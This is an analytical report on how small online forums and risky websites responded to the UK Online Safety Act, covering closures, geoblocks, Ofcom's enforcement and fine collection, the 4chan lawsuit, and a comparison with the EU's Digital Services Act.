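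OGS, an online server for the board game Go, planned a narrower block that would cut British users off from its forums and chat but let them keep playing. In the thread *UK users will soon be unable to access the forums or chat*, one member tried to write the site's risk assessment and concluded that compliance was "not impossible but pretty daunting". The member thought OGS would not count as a large service and probably not as a risky one, so the main requirements would be moderation, a complaints process, suitable terms and a way to block other users. Another member objected that private messages alone made the site risky, since bad actors could easily abuse them. A third agreed that the practical effect was mostly paperwork, but was still willing to conclude that blocking the UK would be easier than finding out what the law required.

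That discussion is good evidence that the effort of understanding the Act can be enough on its own to make a provider withdraw. The participants were technically minded and had time to spare, yet some still preferred to block British users even after the group reached a fairly reassuring answer.

### Dropped features

Richard Fairhurst has run Charlbury in the Cotswolds, a website for a small Oxfordshire town, since 2001. He closed the debate board, where residents discussed off-topic issues, and kept the rest of the site open. He complained about the demands on administrators and the potential liability, and predicted that the burden would push people from small British sites towards "the American giants". Open Rights Group and Archive Team count Charlbury as a closure.

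GamingOnLinux abruptly shut its forum in December 2024 but kept its news site running. It later restored the old posts as a read-only archive after users asked for it.

Owners dropped private messaging more often than any other feature. The mIRC forums, Miraheze and a forum for the Ada programming language all disabled it, and the Ada forum also began checking images before they appeared. The choice makes sense because moderators cannot easily see private messages and strangers can use them to approach children. Removing them also does little harm to a public forum, as members can still talk publicly.

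In October 2025 Jon, the owner of Access World, a forum about Microsoft's database software, closed its politics section "due to legal jeopardy". Jon (2025) said the section might reopen if a new government repealed the Act.

The science fiction writer Charles Stross announced in December 2024 that he would permanently close comments on his blog in March 2025. He later said an exception might let him keep them. The Act's exemption for comments on a provider's own content covers most blogs, so his original plan was probably unnecessary.

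### The Hamster Forum and Ready To Go

The press often used the Hamster Forum as an example. On 14 March 2025 its operators announced that it would close two days later, saying it had always been perfectly safe but they could not meet the Act's requirements. It reopened after two months, apparently with its old content intact, and Archive Team found it still online in August. Few of those who had reported the closure reported the reopening. Linklaters' *The first (proper) year of the UK’s Online Safety Act #1*, a law firm's review of 2025, still describes the forum as closed.

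Ready To Go, a message board for Sunderland football supporters, warned its members that "the end is nigh". When Archive Team checked on 25 March 2025, the warning was gone and there were recent posts, so the board appears to have stayed open.

### LFGSS and Microcosm

Dee Kitchen ran the cycling forum London Fixed Gear and Single-Speed (LFGSS) on Microcosm, a platform that Kitchen had written and that hosted about 300 communities for free. On 16 December 2024, the day Ofcom published its first final codes, Kitchen announced that all the communities would close on 16 March 2025 and that the servers would be deleted.

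*Death Of A Forum*, an article on the American technology blog Techdirt, reproduces much of the announcement. Kitchen expected compliance to cost tens of thousands of pounds over a prolonged period, while LFGSS received a few hundred pounds a month in donations, slightly less than it cost to run. Even with the money, Kitchen would have faced "disproportionately high personal liability".

Kitchen also feared that banned users would use the Act for revenge. In 28 years of running forums, Kitchen had faced death threats, stalkers, fake copyright notices and an attempt to have a domain name revoked, all from people whose posts or accounts had been moderated. In *Lfgss shutting down 16th March 2025*, a Hacker News post, Kitchen wrote that hiring lawyers to comply with the Act would not remove this risk. Kitchen told the Telegraph that the law was too vague and too broad to justify the personal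 risk, according to *Hundreds of websites to shut down under UKs chilling internet laws* (2024).

Parts of Kitchen's reading of the Act were wrong or at least doubtful. Kitchen believed that living in the UK brought the forums into scope, but the test concerns a service's users and the risk to them, not where its owner lives. A London cycling forum is in scope either way. Kitchen also thought the Act would require scanning images for child sexual abuse material, which another Hacker News user disputed. A small, low-risk forum has no such duty. According to *LFGSS Shutting Down and The Online Safety Act* (2024), a thread on the rival cycling site Singletrack, Kitchen seemed to regard the forum as multi-risk from the outset because it had no age checks and members could post without prior approval. But multi-risk status depends on the provider's own risk ratings, and a cycling forum with no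 history of serious trouble could probably justify low ones.

The fear that a hostile user could take revenge by posting illegal images and then reporting the forum for them is harder to dismiss. A single illegal post does not put a provider in breach, because the duties concern the systems for preventing and removing such content, but the forum's owner would still have to deal with the consequences. Members of the Singletrack thread later pointed to a BBC report about the parenting site Mumsnet as a possible case of such revenge.

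The number of forums also made Kitchen's position unusual. If each of Microcosm's 300 communities counted as a separate service, then at IFTAS's estimate of four to eight hours per hobby forum, assessing them all would take 1,200 to 2,400 hours, or roughly 30 to 60 weeks of full-time work. One assessment for the whole platform would take far less time, but it would have to cover communities with very different subjects and members. Kitchen would have needed good legal advice to know which approach was allowed.

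Singletrack expected to cope with the rules. Mark, a staff member whom Ofcom had invited to workshops on how to explain them, wrote that there would be some administration at the start and that LFGSS had probably overreacted. But Singletrack is a publishing business, and Mark had heard about the rules from the regulator in person. Another poster in the thread thought a penalty was unlikely, but would still have given up in Kitchen's place, as someone "doing it for love and not a living".

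Gilbert reported in September 2025 that LFGSS had closed temporarily and was online again, but did not explain who was running it or how they were meeting the duties. Most of the other communities on Microcosm seem to have closed. In briantrumpet's thread *Bike Radar forum refugees*, a listener summarised a BBC Radio 4 interview from about 17 March 2025 in which the manager of LFGSS said that most of the roughly 300 sites had closed, apart from the French ones. That account is second-hand and early, and some of those communities may since have reopened elsewhere. The French forums presumably had few British members, which may be why they were kept.

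LFGSS is open, but Linklaters still treats it as closed, and so does *Keeping an Independent Discussion Forum Alive Under the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), an otherwise careful article by another forum's administrator.

### Lobsters

Peter Bhat Harkins, the administrator of Lobsters, announced in early January 2025 that the site would block British visitors from 16 March and appealed to its UK users for help. He had disabled the block by 20 March, before it took effect.

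In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) republished, Harkins still said that a hobby site could not comply with the Act and would need expensive legal advice just to understand its obligations. He put the law at 250 pages and Ofcom's guidance at more than 3,000, spread over 36 web pages with further links hidden in collapsible sections. Even after following every link, he could not be sure he had found everything. But he now thought the risk was low enough to leave the site open and block the UK only if Ofcom threatened it directly.

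In terms of the inequality, Harkins still considered the cost of compliance prohibitive, but he had lowered his estimate of the expected penalty, *P*, enough to prefer ignoring the law to blocking British users. The Hamster Forum and Lobsters both reversed course, but Harkins kept Lobsters open without accepting that it could meet the duties. A survey that only counted open sites would make the Act look easier to comply with than Harkins found it.

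Harkins's page count overstates what a small forum has to read. Gilbert, who tried Ofcom's tools, mentions an 84-page guide to risk assessment and a 33-page form for recording the results. These total 117 pages, about 4% of Harkins's count, though they are not all the relevant guidance. Gilbert still found the tools confusing, with links that led in circles, and his "heart sank" at the prospect of the reading. He came away sympathetic to volunteers who had given up, although he supports the Act and thinks critics have exaggerated the problem.

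### Owners who stayed open

Forums that comply have no reason to publish a closure notice, so the best accounts of compliance come from owners who wanted to help others. In 2026, the administrator of The Philosophy Forum, an independent site founded in 2015, described how he had complied. He rewrote the guidelines, set a minimum age of 13, wrote a handbook for moderators and assessed the risks to children, which he found relatively low. He also moved the forum to new software that records moderators' decisions.

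The move took a lot of work, including custom programming to turn the old posts into an archive, and every member had to create a new account. But the administrator had wanted better software for some time and saw the Act as an opportunity to get it. Attributing all of this work to the Act would be as misleading as blaming the Act alone for the closure of Eastleigh Online's forum, which was already declining.

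He advises other administrators not to panic. He thinks the Act's broad wording led people to overestimate what it required, and notes that Ofcom had not pursued any small community forums. He also urges them not to ignore the law, particularly if they live in the UK.

In his 2026 talk *online safety laws and foss projects*, Brown, the lawyer who keeps the list of closures, told volunteers who run free software projects that they might reasonably decide to do nothing for now, if they judged the risk of enforcement low and followed developments. He called the legal frameworks onerous but still recommended at least a basic written risk assessment, because having done something would put volunteers in a better position if a regulator contacted them. He publishes sample assessments for others to adapt.

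Brown also pointed out that the risk is easier to judge once a law has been in force for a while. Owners who decided in December 2024 had no enforcement record to go by. Earlier that month, *The Forthcoming Online Safety Act* (Drago, 2024) quoted a forum owner who found it almost impossible to predict the problems because Ofcom had yet to publish the documents everything depended on. The timing may explain a good part of the difference between owners who closed and owners who stayed, and attitudes to risk probably explain much of the rest. In *Online Safety Act (Nieuwe OfCom-regels)*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, one participant described the danger as "low-probability but high-cost" and expected owners to respond according to temperament.

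### Why there is no reliable rate

No published survey or recount, including any from 2026, appears to show what share of small services withdrew. Baker and Killock (2025) state in *Briefing*, which Open Rights Group prepared for a parliamentary debate, that many small sites block UK users or shut down because they cannot meet the Act's demands. They cite the group's own list as evidence. Gilbert uses Brown's 22 closures to argue instead that only a small number of forums have closed.

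Neither the 15 entries nor the 22 closures can settle this. Dividing 22 by Ofcom's estimate of more than 100,000 services in scope gives about 0.02%, but the 22 are only the closures Brown heard about, and the 100,000 includes large companies and many types of service other than forums. The result also depends heavily on what counts as one withdrawal. Microcosm is one entry on Archive Team's list, but if each of its 300 communities had an entry, the combined total would rise from 23 decisions to about 320.

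The lists also include plans that owners later abandoned. At least four of the 23 decisions, those about LFGSS, the Hamster Forum, Lobsters and Ready To Go, did not turn out as announced or did not last. The true number may be higher because nobody seems to have followed up on most of the others.

Small forums were also closing long before the Act. PC Gamer's *The BioWare forums are closing down forever* (2016) reported that the game developer was closing its public forums because fans and staff were spending more time on social media. In *This Forum is Being Shutdown Soon*, the owner of a technology forum explained that it cost money, hardly anyone used it, and the moderators had gradually left. PC Gamer's *RPG Maker forums are closing* (2026) describes the loss of a community with nearly 15 years of posts and does not suggest that the Act was to blame. Some of the British forums on the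 lists would have closed by now anyway. An owner who is tired of running a forum has good reason to mention the new law in the closing notice, and may sincerely believe it was the cause.

Missing cases, on the other hand, make the count too low. Only one of Open Rights Group's 15 entries is a geoblock, and only four of Archive Team's 21 are, including the one that Lobsters abandoned. Since most services in scope operate from overseas, the lists have probably missed many foreign blocks. Kandi Patterns, which offers bracelet patterns, is on Melon Farmers' list only because someone in Britain wanted a pattern or went looking for blocked sites.

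A researcher could still produce a decent estimate by taking a random sample of small forums that were active in late 2024 and visiting each one from a British connection and a foreign one. A similar sample of forums with hardly any British users would show how many would have closed anyway. Web archives could help identify many of the closures, but an archive that copies sites from outside the UK would record a geoblocked site as working normally.

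## What Ofcom's enforcement record shows

The volunteers' lists consist mostly of harmless sites whose owners announced that they were leaving, while Ofcom's records cover services that the regulator contacted because it thought them dangerous. Many of the services Ofcom contacted also withdrew from the UK. Their owners rarely explained why, but Ofcom checked whether they had gone, which nobody did systematically for the hobby forums.

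### Who withdrew and who complied

File-sharing services, which offenders often use to distribute child sexual abuse material, were among the first to become unavailable in the UK. In October 2025 Ofcom closed its cases against Krakenfiles, Nippydrive, Nippyshare and Nippyspace because all four had restricted access from the UK. Yolobit had become unavailable in June, apparently worldwide, about five days after Ofcom opened a case against it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Yolobit* (2025). Nippybox became unavailable in the UK the same month, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications closed investigation into Nippybox*.

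Three file-sharing services complied instead. 1Fichier and Gofile adopted perceptual hash matching, a way of detecting known abuse images and near copies of them. Mega did the same for its service Transfer.it in 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), Ofcom gave Mega time to fix the problem and never opened a formal investigation.

Ofcom also has a taskforce for small but risky services, which has been focusing on sites that mainly host content harmful to children. Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026) reported in August that seven of these sites had blocked the UK, five of them dedicated to graphic violence and two to suicide content. Two other graphic violence sites introduced age assurance. *Seven harmful-content sites block UK access following Ofcom scrutiny* (Howse, 2026) reports that Ofcom sent warning letters to three more services that had failed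 to engage with it.

Pornography providers' responses were more mixed. The provider of fapello.com blocked the UK after Ofcom began formal enforcement, but Ofcom (2026) still fined it £630,000 in July 2026. Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025) records that two other providers, Duplanto and Itai Tech, also blocked the UK, while Kick Online introduced age checks. Digital Watch's *UK’s Ofcom fines adult website over missing age checks* reported that Youngtek Solutions added age checks to every site under investigation. Score Internet Group did the same, according to Mondaq's *What's that coming over the hill*. First Time Videos blocked British users.

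Ofcom (2026) fined Xgroovy's provider £730,000 in September, and Reed Smith reports that the site introduced age checks and then geoblocked the UK. By the time it left, the provider had already paid to install the checks, which was most of *F* in the inequality. A provider in that position must be worried about something else, such as the price of each check, British visitors who refuse to prove their age, or further trouble with the regulator.

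Ofcom's figures on how services have dealt with intimate images shared without consent are too vague to be added together. By late October 2026, Ofcom had approached 25 high-risk services. Its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) says that "several" were adopting StopNCII, a shared system for recognising such images, and that "several" had geoblocked the UK.

| Type of service | Withdrew from the UK | Complied | Other known responses |
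|---|---|---|---|
| File-sharing | 6 | 3 | |
| Violent and other harmful content | 7 | 2 | 3 failed to engage |
| Suicide forum under formal investigation | 1 | 0 | |
| Pornography | 5 | 3 | Many cases still open |
| Intimate images | "Several" | "Several" | 2 under investigation |
| Total, leaving out intimate images | 19 | 8 | |

Of the services that either left or complied, about 70% (19 of 27) left. The figure depends on how one counts, because Ofcom sometimes reports on sites and sometimes on the companies behind them. The four services whose names begin with "Nippy" may well have one owner, and treating them as one reduces the withdrawals from 19 to 16. Youngtek, which complied, counts as one provider but had at least four sites, and counting four raises the cases of compliance from 8 to 11. With both changes, the share that left falls to 59%.

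None of these percentages can be applied to small services in general. Ofcom says it selected the pornography providers it began investigating in November 2025 based on risk of harm and number of users, and included sites whose audience had grown sharply since the July deadline for age checks. By August 2026 it had investigated more than 100 platforms, about one in a thousand of the services it regulates. Services like these face expensive duties that a low-risk forum does not, such as age checks and image matching, and many had ignored the law until Ofcom wrote to them.

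None of the hobby forums on the volunteers' lists appears among Ofcom's results, which supports the view of the Philosophy Forum's administrator that Ofcom was not pursuing small community sites. The regulator's figures and the volunteers' lists therefore have to be read together. Even then they miss a lot, because Ofcom would have had no reason to notice, for example, a small Canadian forum that blocked British visitors in March 2025 without telling anyone.

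Ofcom has good evidence that it influenced the decisions of the services it did contact. Yolobit disappeared within days of the investigation, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The evidence on Duplanto is less clear. It blocked the UK shortly after the age-check duty took effect on 25 July 2025, and Ofcom opened its case on 30 July, so Duplanto may have been responding to the law itself.

Ofcom also treated Duplanto more leniently than most. It closed the case in March 2026 without deciding whether the company had broken the law, although it said that Duplanto remained subject to the Act. Score Internet Group introduced age checks after its deadline and was not fined either. Providers that held out longer were fined, though they may not have paid. A geoblock may stop a breach from continuing, but Ofcom can still fine the provider for the months before the block.

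### The suicide forum

In 2025, Ofcom opened its first investigation under the Act, into an online suicide forum whose provider is based in the United States. Citing the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, Ofcom says the forum has reportedly been linked to over 130 deaths in the UK. Several coroners have mentioned the forum in their reports.

The forum responded with a geoblock in July 2025, but its page for British visitors promoted ways round the block. The forum removed that message after Ofcom objected. In October 2025 Ofcom kept the investigation open and put the forum on a watchlist. As described earlier, people in the UK could still reach the forum through a mirror site, and registered UK members could still log in.

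In May 2026 Ofcom found the provider in breach of its duties, fined it £950,000 and ordered it to comply. Ofcom also warned that it was preparing to ask a court to block the site. The forum then closed the login route. On 20 July Ofcom announced that the vast majority of UK users without a VPN could no longer access the site, and that it no longer had legal grounds to seek a court block.

The threat of a court order probably did more than the fine to make the provider repair its geoblock. The provider did not pay by the 12 June deadline, but it did make the repair, the one step that would prevent an application to court. An unpaid fine alone does not justify a business disruption measure. Ofcom considered a conditional order that would take effect automatically if the forum removed its block, but found that the Act does not provide for one. Criminal proceedings were not available either.

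Ofcom had some success outside the Act's formal powers. Major search engines removed links to the forum after the investigation. Ofcom also wrote to internet providers to confirm that its net neutrality guidance, which concerns equal treatment of internet traffic, does not stop them from using their content filters to block suicide material.

As Smith summarises it, campaigners for stronger regulation regard Ofcom's enforcement more broadly as a paper tiger, because Ofcom is too averse to risk, reads the Act too narrowly, lacks strong enough powers, or all three. They can point to the forum case, where the block leaked for much of a year, the fine is unpaid, and the provider can switch the block off at any time.

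Ofcom replies that it used its powers as fully as the law allows and that the result will protect people in the UK. It accepts that geoblocks do not remove all risk, particularly for people who use VPNs, and that the outcome may not bring closure to bereaved families. It promises to act quickly if the block is removed. In response to wider criticism that it is slow, Ofcom told a House of Lords committee that it has to consult, gather evidence, consider human rights law and let firms respond before it decides.

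Ofcom seems to be right on the narrow legal point, since the provider has now shut out nearly everyone in the UK. Whether Parliament should have written the law that way is a separate question, and Ofcom itself wants the law changed.

### Stronger powers over sites that have left

In a letter of October 2026, Griffiths set out ideas for strengthening business disruption measures:

- Ofcom could apply for an order in advance against a service that is no longer in breach, for instance because it has geoblocked the UK or taken its site down, if the provider could easily make it available again.
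- Ofcom could seek an order because a provider has not paid a fine.
- Courts could grant urgent interim orders on reasonable suspicion of a breach, where Ofcom now needs nearly as much evidence as for a full order.
- An order could extend to new copies of a site without a return to court.

Griffiths also suggested letting Ofcom demand temporary action from a provider in urgent cases, without waiting for a court. The government is reviewing the law with Ofcom. In September 2026 the minister Lisa Nandy said there was "really a problem" with the regulator's ability to enforce the rules (Koopman, 2026, *Lisa Nandy admits 'problem' with Ofcom enforcement of online safety rules*).

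An advance order would have prevented the forum's provider from restoring British access by changing a setting, and let Ofcom deal with mirror sites more quickly. It might also have let internet providers block the few existing members who can still get in without a VPN. But it would have done little about VPN users, because a British internet provider sees only their connection to the VPN.

Blocking a site for an unpaid fine would mainly deter providers that still want British users. A site that has already geoblocked the UK would lose almost nothing from a court block, so blocking would be a poor way to make its owner pay.

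These changes pose little risk to harmless sites, since a court would be unlikely to order internet providers to block a bead-pattern site that already blocks UK users. The first proposal would still make geoblocking less attractive, because a provider that withdrew could be less confident that Ofcom would stop pursuing it.

### Whether a geoblock is a safety success

Ofcom counts geoblocks among its achievements. In its August 2026 announcement, it grouped the seven sites that had blocked the UK with the two that had added age checks under one headline about protecting children, and described a geoblock as "a way to protect UK users".

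This is reasonable where children are concerned. A working geoblock on a site full of graphic violence keeps out every child using a British connection. An age check on the same site would let some children through by mistake, and if it applied only in Britain, a VPN would get round it as easily as a geoblock. The geoblock also shuts out adults who have a legal right to see the material, which restricts freedom of expression but does not reduce safety.

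The benefit is smaller if users move to another site. Ofcom found that two file-sharing services under investigation were redirecting visitors to a third, Pixeldrain. Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services* says Pixeldrain had not at first taken appropriate measures against child sexual abuse material. Ofcom approached Pixeldrain's provider, but it cannot count on a redirect to show where users have gone in every case.

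Geoblocking also leaves the service unchanged for everybody else. Krakenfiles blocked the UK, which made it unavailable to most British users but no safer for anyone else. Gofile instead adopted hash matching, which probably made it harder for users in any country to share abuse images there. British children may appear in images that people in other countries download. Hash matching therefore does more good, though Ofcom can reasonably accept either response because its duty is to people in the UK.

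There is little evidence yet of how much this has changed what children see. According to Reed Smith's log, an Ofcom report published in October 2026 found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content in the nine months after the child safety duties began. Ofcom called this "concerning". The nine months ended in about April 2026, so some of the seven blocks may have come too late to affect the result, and the sites involved may account for only a small part of what children encounter.

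Ofcom also tested search tools, according to the same log. Almost 30% of searches for gore returned links to sites that appeared to have neither age checks nor a UK block, as did about 20% of searches for pornography. Ofcom used versions of the tools meant for developers, so ordinary users might see different results. Still, after several sites had left, people could apparently find graphic violence elsewhere without much trouble.

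In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that the regulator should judge itself by whether people are better looked after, and he promised to publish measures of progress. A useful measure would have to track what users do after a site is blocked, because the number of blocks cannot show how many children stopped seeing the material.

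### Who pays the fines

For a long time, the public could not easily find out whether companies were paying their fines. In *Porn platforms’ UK age-check fines spotlight questions over Ofcom’s transparency* (February 2026), Figueiredo found little information on payments and reported that campaigners wanted Ofcom to disclose more about its dealings with platforms. Hoddinott and Storey, writing for the radio station LBC, later established that one of six fined companies had paid, and that Ofcom had recovered £55,000 out of more than £3 million.

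Someone then asked for the totals under freedom of information law. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) reported £6.1 million in fines against nine companies based overseas or of unknown location by the end of June. Ofcom refused to give even a rough band for the amount collected, citing a legal ban on disclosing information about particular businesses. Seven weeks later, Griffiths's letter to the Lords committee gave the overall amount collected, the £135,000 mentioned earlier. That was just under 2% of all fines, about the same share as when LBC asked.

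Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, gave MPs more detail on 20 October. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an account of the hearing by the political website Guido Fawkes. According to that account, companies had paid two of eleven fines, four of the offending sites had geoblocked the UK, and three were still running unchanged. The account is mistaken about the eleven, which is the number of providers, not fines.

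The table shows ten of those providers. The amounts leave out daily penalties.

| Provider | Fines | Response | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itai Tech | £55,000 | Geoblocked | Yes |
| First Time Videos | £80,000 | Geoblocked | Yes |
| 4chan | £540,000 | Refused to comply | No |
| Youngtek Solutions | £600,000 | Added age checks | No |
| Provider of fapello.com | £630,000 | Geoblocked | No |
| Provider of Xgroovy | £730,000 | Added age checks, then geoblocked | No |
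| Kick Online | £830,000 | Added age checks | No |
| Suicide forum | £950,000 | Geoblocked | No |
| AVS Group | £1,050,000 | Some sites had no age checks when fined | No |
| 8579 LLC | £1,400,000 | One site still in breach when fined; others had a new provider | No |

Both companies that paid had also blocked the UK, so five of these ten had withdrawn. The four geoblocked sites that Dawes mentioned are therefore probably all among the nine providers that have not paid. If so, six of the eleven fined providers withdrew from the UK, three carried on as before, and the other two, which would be Youngtek and Kick Online, introduced age checks.

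The two fines that companies paid are the smallest in the table. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a company may well be more willing to pay £55,000 than £950,000 to close a case. Fines are also difficult to recover abroad. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) explains that some providers have set themselves up to avoid enforcement, for example by registering in places that require companies to disclose little about themselves.

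A change of operator can also complicate enforcement. Shortly before Ofcom fined 8579 LLC, the terms of service on four of its sites began to name a different company, Reply Buzzer. Ofcom had to open a new investigation into Reply Buzzer, which then failed to answer a request for information.

Under the present law, a foreign provider can ignore Ofcom until it is fined, then geoblock the UK, refuse to pay and still avoid a court block. It loses its British users and owes a debt that Ofcom may never collect, so its expected penalty, *P*, is far lower than the fine itself. Ofcom expects more success in collecting from large companies, which are more likely to have assets in the UK. If it is right, large firms and providers who live in Britain, including volunteers, have the most to fear from a fine.

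### Refusal and the 4chan case

Some providers neither comply nor leave. The best known is 4chan, an American message board whose users post anonymously. In 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its illegal content risk assessment and its worldwide revenue, but it supplied neither. Ofcom fined it £20,000 that October and added daily penalties that totalled £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it a further £520,000: £450,000 for having no age checks to keep children from pornography, £50,000 over the risk assessment and £20,000 over its terms of service.

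4chan could have satisfied Ofcom without changing anything for its American users. The law firm RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) points out that the Act concerns people in the UK, and that a global platform can meet its duties with controls that apply only there. A geoblock would probably also have ended the breach, but 4chan objected in principle to taking orders from a British regulator.

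In August 2025 the companies behind 4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They argued that Ofcom's demands violated their constitutional rights, including freedom of speech under the First Amendment. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026.

Curcio (2026) explains in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that Contreras decided only that Ofcom was immune. American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits, with an exception for commercial activity. Contreras found that Ofcom had been acting as a regulator, which private businesses do not do. He did not decide whether its demands violated the First Amendment or whether it could collect its fines in the United States. He wrote that the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword" instead of as a shield,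 and that they could still raise their objections if Ofcom came to an American court for the money.

*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes Contreras's remarks that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution and do not necessarily have to enforce foreign penalties. Preston Byrne, who represents 4chan, takes these remarks as a clear sign that Ofcom would lose in an American court. But they were not needed to decide the case, so they do not bind another judge, and the first applies only if the forums' constitutional argument is correct.

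Byrne's title also goes further than what Dawes said. She told MPs that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money. This admits that some fines may be uncollectable, but it does not mean Ofcom has dropped the case. Because 4chan is still breaking the Act's rules, Ofcom can already ask a British court to have the site blocked. Byrne expects that it may, and says 4chan is willing to accept that.

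4chan's choice not to geoblock is consistent with the inequality. It told the court that it has no presence, infrastructure or operations abroad, so a British fine can do it little harm for now. A geoblock would lose its British users immediately, whereas without one it keeps them until a court orders a block. The worst likely result is that it loses them later and has legal costs, though Byrne says that its American lawyers worked for free.

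Few other small providers could copy this at so little risk, especially if the people who run them live in Britain or visit regularly. Byrne says that Ofcom has sent demands to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all of them his clients, refused. Ofcom has issued many fines to other providers for not answering its information requests, so the four are best understood as the ones that refused openly.

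The US Congress may make refusal easier. The GRANITE Act, a bill now before both houses, would end immunity for foreign regulators that try to censor Americans and let the people they target sue them in federal court. This would overturn the rule on which 4chan lost. A similar bill, the HOMEFRONT Act, is before the House. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

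If either bill became law, a small American site would have less reason to geoblock the UK out of fear of a fine. It could still lose its British users, because neither bill would stop a British court from ordering British internet providers to block the site.

### Imgur, BitChute and Pornhub

Three well-known withdrawals often come up in arguments about small firms and the Online Safety Act, but none is a typical example.

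Imgur, a large American image host, blocked the UK at the end of September 2025. The regulator involved was the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. It had been investigating how Imgur handled children's personal information and had told the owner, MediaLab, that it intended to impose a fine. Tsai's blog linked to the news under the title "Imgur Blocks UK Users Over Age Verification", which makes the block sound like a result of the Online Safety Act, but repealing that Act would not have ended the investigation.

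BitChute, a video-sharing platform founded in Britain, stopped showing videos to UK viewers in April 2025 and blamed the Act. It belongs in a count of services that withdrew because of the law, but it was an established platform hosting users' videos on a large scale, and moderating it was much more demanding than moderating a volunteer's forum. Its departure is therefore weak evidence about what the Act requires of such forums.

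Pornhub is a large provider, and it withdrew only partly. From 2 February 2026 it refused new UK users but still admitted existing account holders who had passed an age check, according to Digital Watch's *Pornhub to block new UK users over tougher age-check rules*. Its parent company, Aylo, called this a protest against how Ofcom was enforcing the Act. Aylo argued that adults and children were moving to sites that ignored the law, and wanted phones and computers, rather than individual websites, to check ages.

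Aylo had an obvious commercial interest in that argument, but Ofcom's decision to prioritise sites that had grown since the July 2025 deadline suggests the argument had some merit. A provider that complies loses users to those that do not, which gives it less reason to stay in the market. An exemption for small services could make this worse if it covered small pornography sites.

In May 2026 Pornhub adopted an age check that relies on signals from Apple. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 23 September, concerned that Pornhub's operator, Aylo, had not examined the method carefully enough before using it. Pornhub would have counted as a partial withdrawal in a tally from March 2026, but as a service whose compliance was in dispute by October.

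## Comparing laws that exempt small services with laws that do not

The basic duties in the UK's Online Safety Act apply to services of every size, and Mississippi's age-verification law has no exemption for small services. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) exempts most small companies from many of its duties. If size rules drive withdrawals, small services should leave Britain and Mississippi more often than the EU. The public record roughly fits that prediction, but the laws differ in so many other ways that the size rules may explain only part of the pattern.

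### The tiers of the Digital Services Act

The DSA has applied in full since February 2024. It has four tiers, and a service in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Main duties | Relief for small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Every intermediary, from internet providers to forums | Contact points, clear terms, a yearly report on moderation, and a legal representative in the EU if the provider is based elsewhere | Yearly report only |
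| Hosts, which store what users upload | A way to report illegal content, reasons for each removal, and reports to the authorities of suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | None |
| Online platforms, which also show uploads to the public | Appeals, outside dispute settlement, rules on advertising and manipulative design, protection of minors | Nearly everything |
| Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Yearly risk assessments, independent audits, data for researchers, a supervisory fee | None |

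The EU's Digital Services Act exempts micro and small enterprises from the yearly report (Article 15), the platform duties (Article 19) and further duties on marketplaces (Article 29). A firm qualifies if it has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. If it outgrows those limits, it keeps the exemption from the platform duties for another 12 months, unless it has become a very large platform. In the UK government's cost model for the Online Safety Act, about 86% of the firms in scope have fewer than 50 staff.

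A small European forum must still publish its moderation rules, let people report illegal content, and tell a member why it removed a post. Ofcom's short list for low-risk services does not include the last of these duties. But unlike a British forum, a small European one does not have to write a risk assessment or work out whether children are likely to visit.

The DSA may not cover a pure hobby site. It regulates services "normally provided for remuneration", and a forum with no adverts, fees or sales has a fair argument that it falls outside this definition. The phrase comes from older EU law, and European courts read remuneration broadly, so the forum's owner could not be certain.

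Small providers outside the EU have an extra duty. Article 13 requires them to appoint a legal representative in a member state where they offer the service, whatever their size. The representative needs enough power and resources to deal with the authorities, who can hold it liable for the provider's failures, so few people would do the job unpaid. The duty applies only if the service has a substantial connection to the EU, such as targeting a member state or having a significant number of users relative to its population. An American forum with a few dozen European members is probably outside the law's scope, but one with a large German following is probably covered and faces a fixed cost that a German competitor avoids.

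### Why few small services seem to have left the EU

Few small services are on record as closing or blocking the EU because of the DSA, and nobody appears to keep a list like Neil Brown's or Archive Team's. The exemption for small services is the obvious explanation for sites based in the EU. It explains less about sites based elsewhere, because they must still appoint a legal representative under Article 13, and that fixed compliance cost should lead small providers to geoblock. Some of these providers are presumably out of scope, and many others may not know about Article 13 or may have decided to ignore it.

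Small providers risk smaller fines for ignoring the DSA than for ignoring the Online Safety Act. The DSA sets the maximum fine at 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, with no fixed sum as an alternative. If a forum's only turnover is €3,000 in donations, 6% is €180. The Online Safety Act's maximum for the same forum is £18 million, over 100,000 times as much. The DSA itself therefore doesn't expose a volunteer running such a forum to a ruinous fine, though national laws fill in the details of its penalties and may increase the exposure in some countries.

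Enforcement of the DSA has also been less visible to small sites than enforcement of the UK's Online Safety Act. The European Commission supervises the very large platforms, and national authorities deal with most of the rest. In May 2025 the Commission took five member states to the EU's Court of Justice because they had not appointed an authority or given it the powers it needed. A small provider in 2025 could easily have heard nothing about the DSA from a regulator, while Ofcom was giving talks to small providers and telling them that the UK law covered them.

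The EU is also a much larger market, with about 450 million people to the UK's 69 million, so a site that geoblocks the EU usually loses more users. Some exits may also have gone unnoticed. A Polish or Greek forum that closed because of the DSA would have announced it in Polish or Greek, and the English-speaking volunteers who track British closures would probably not have seen it.

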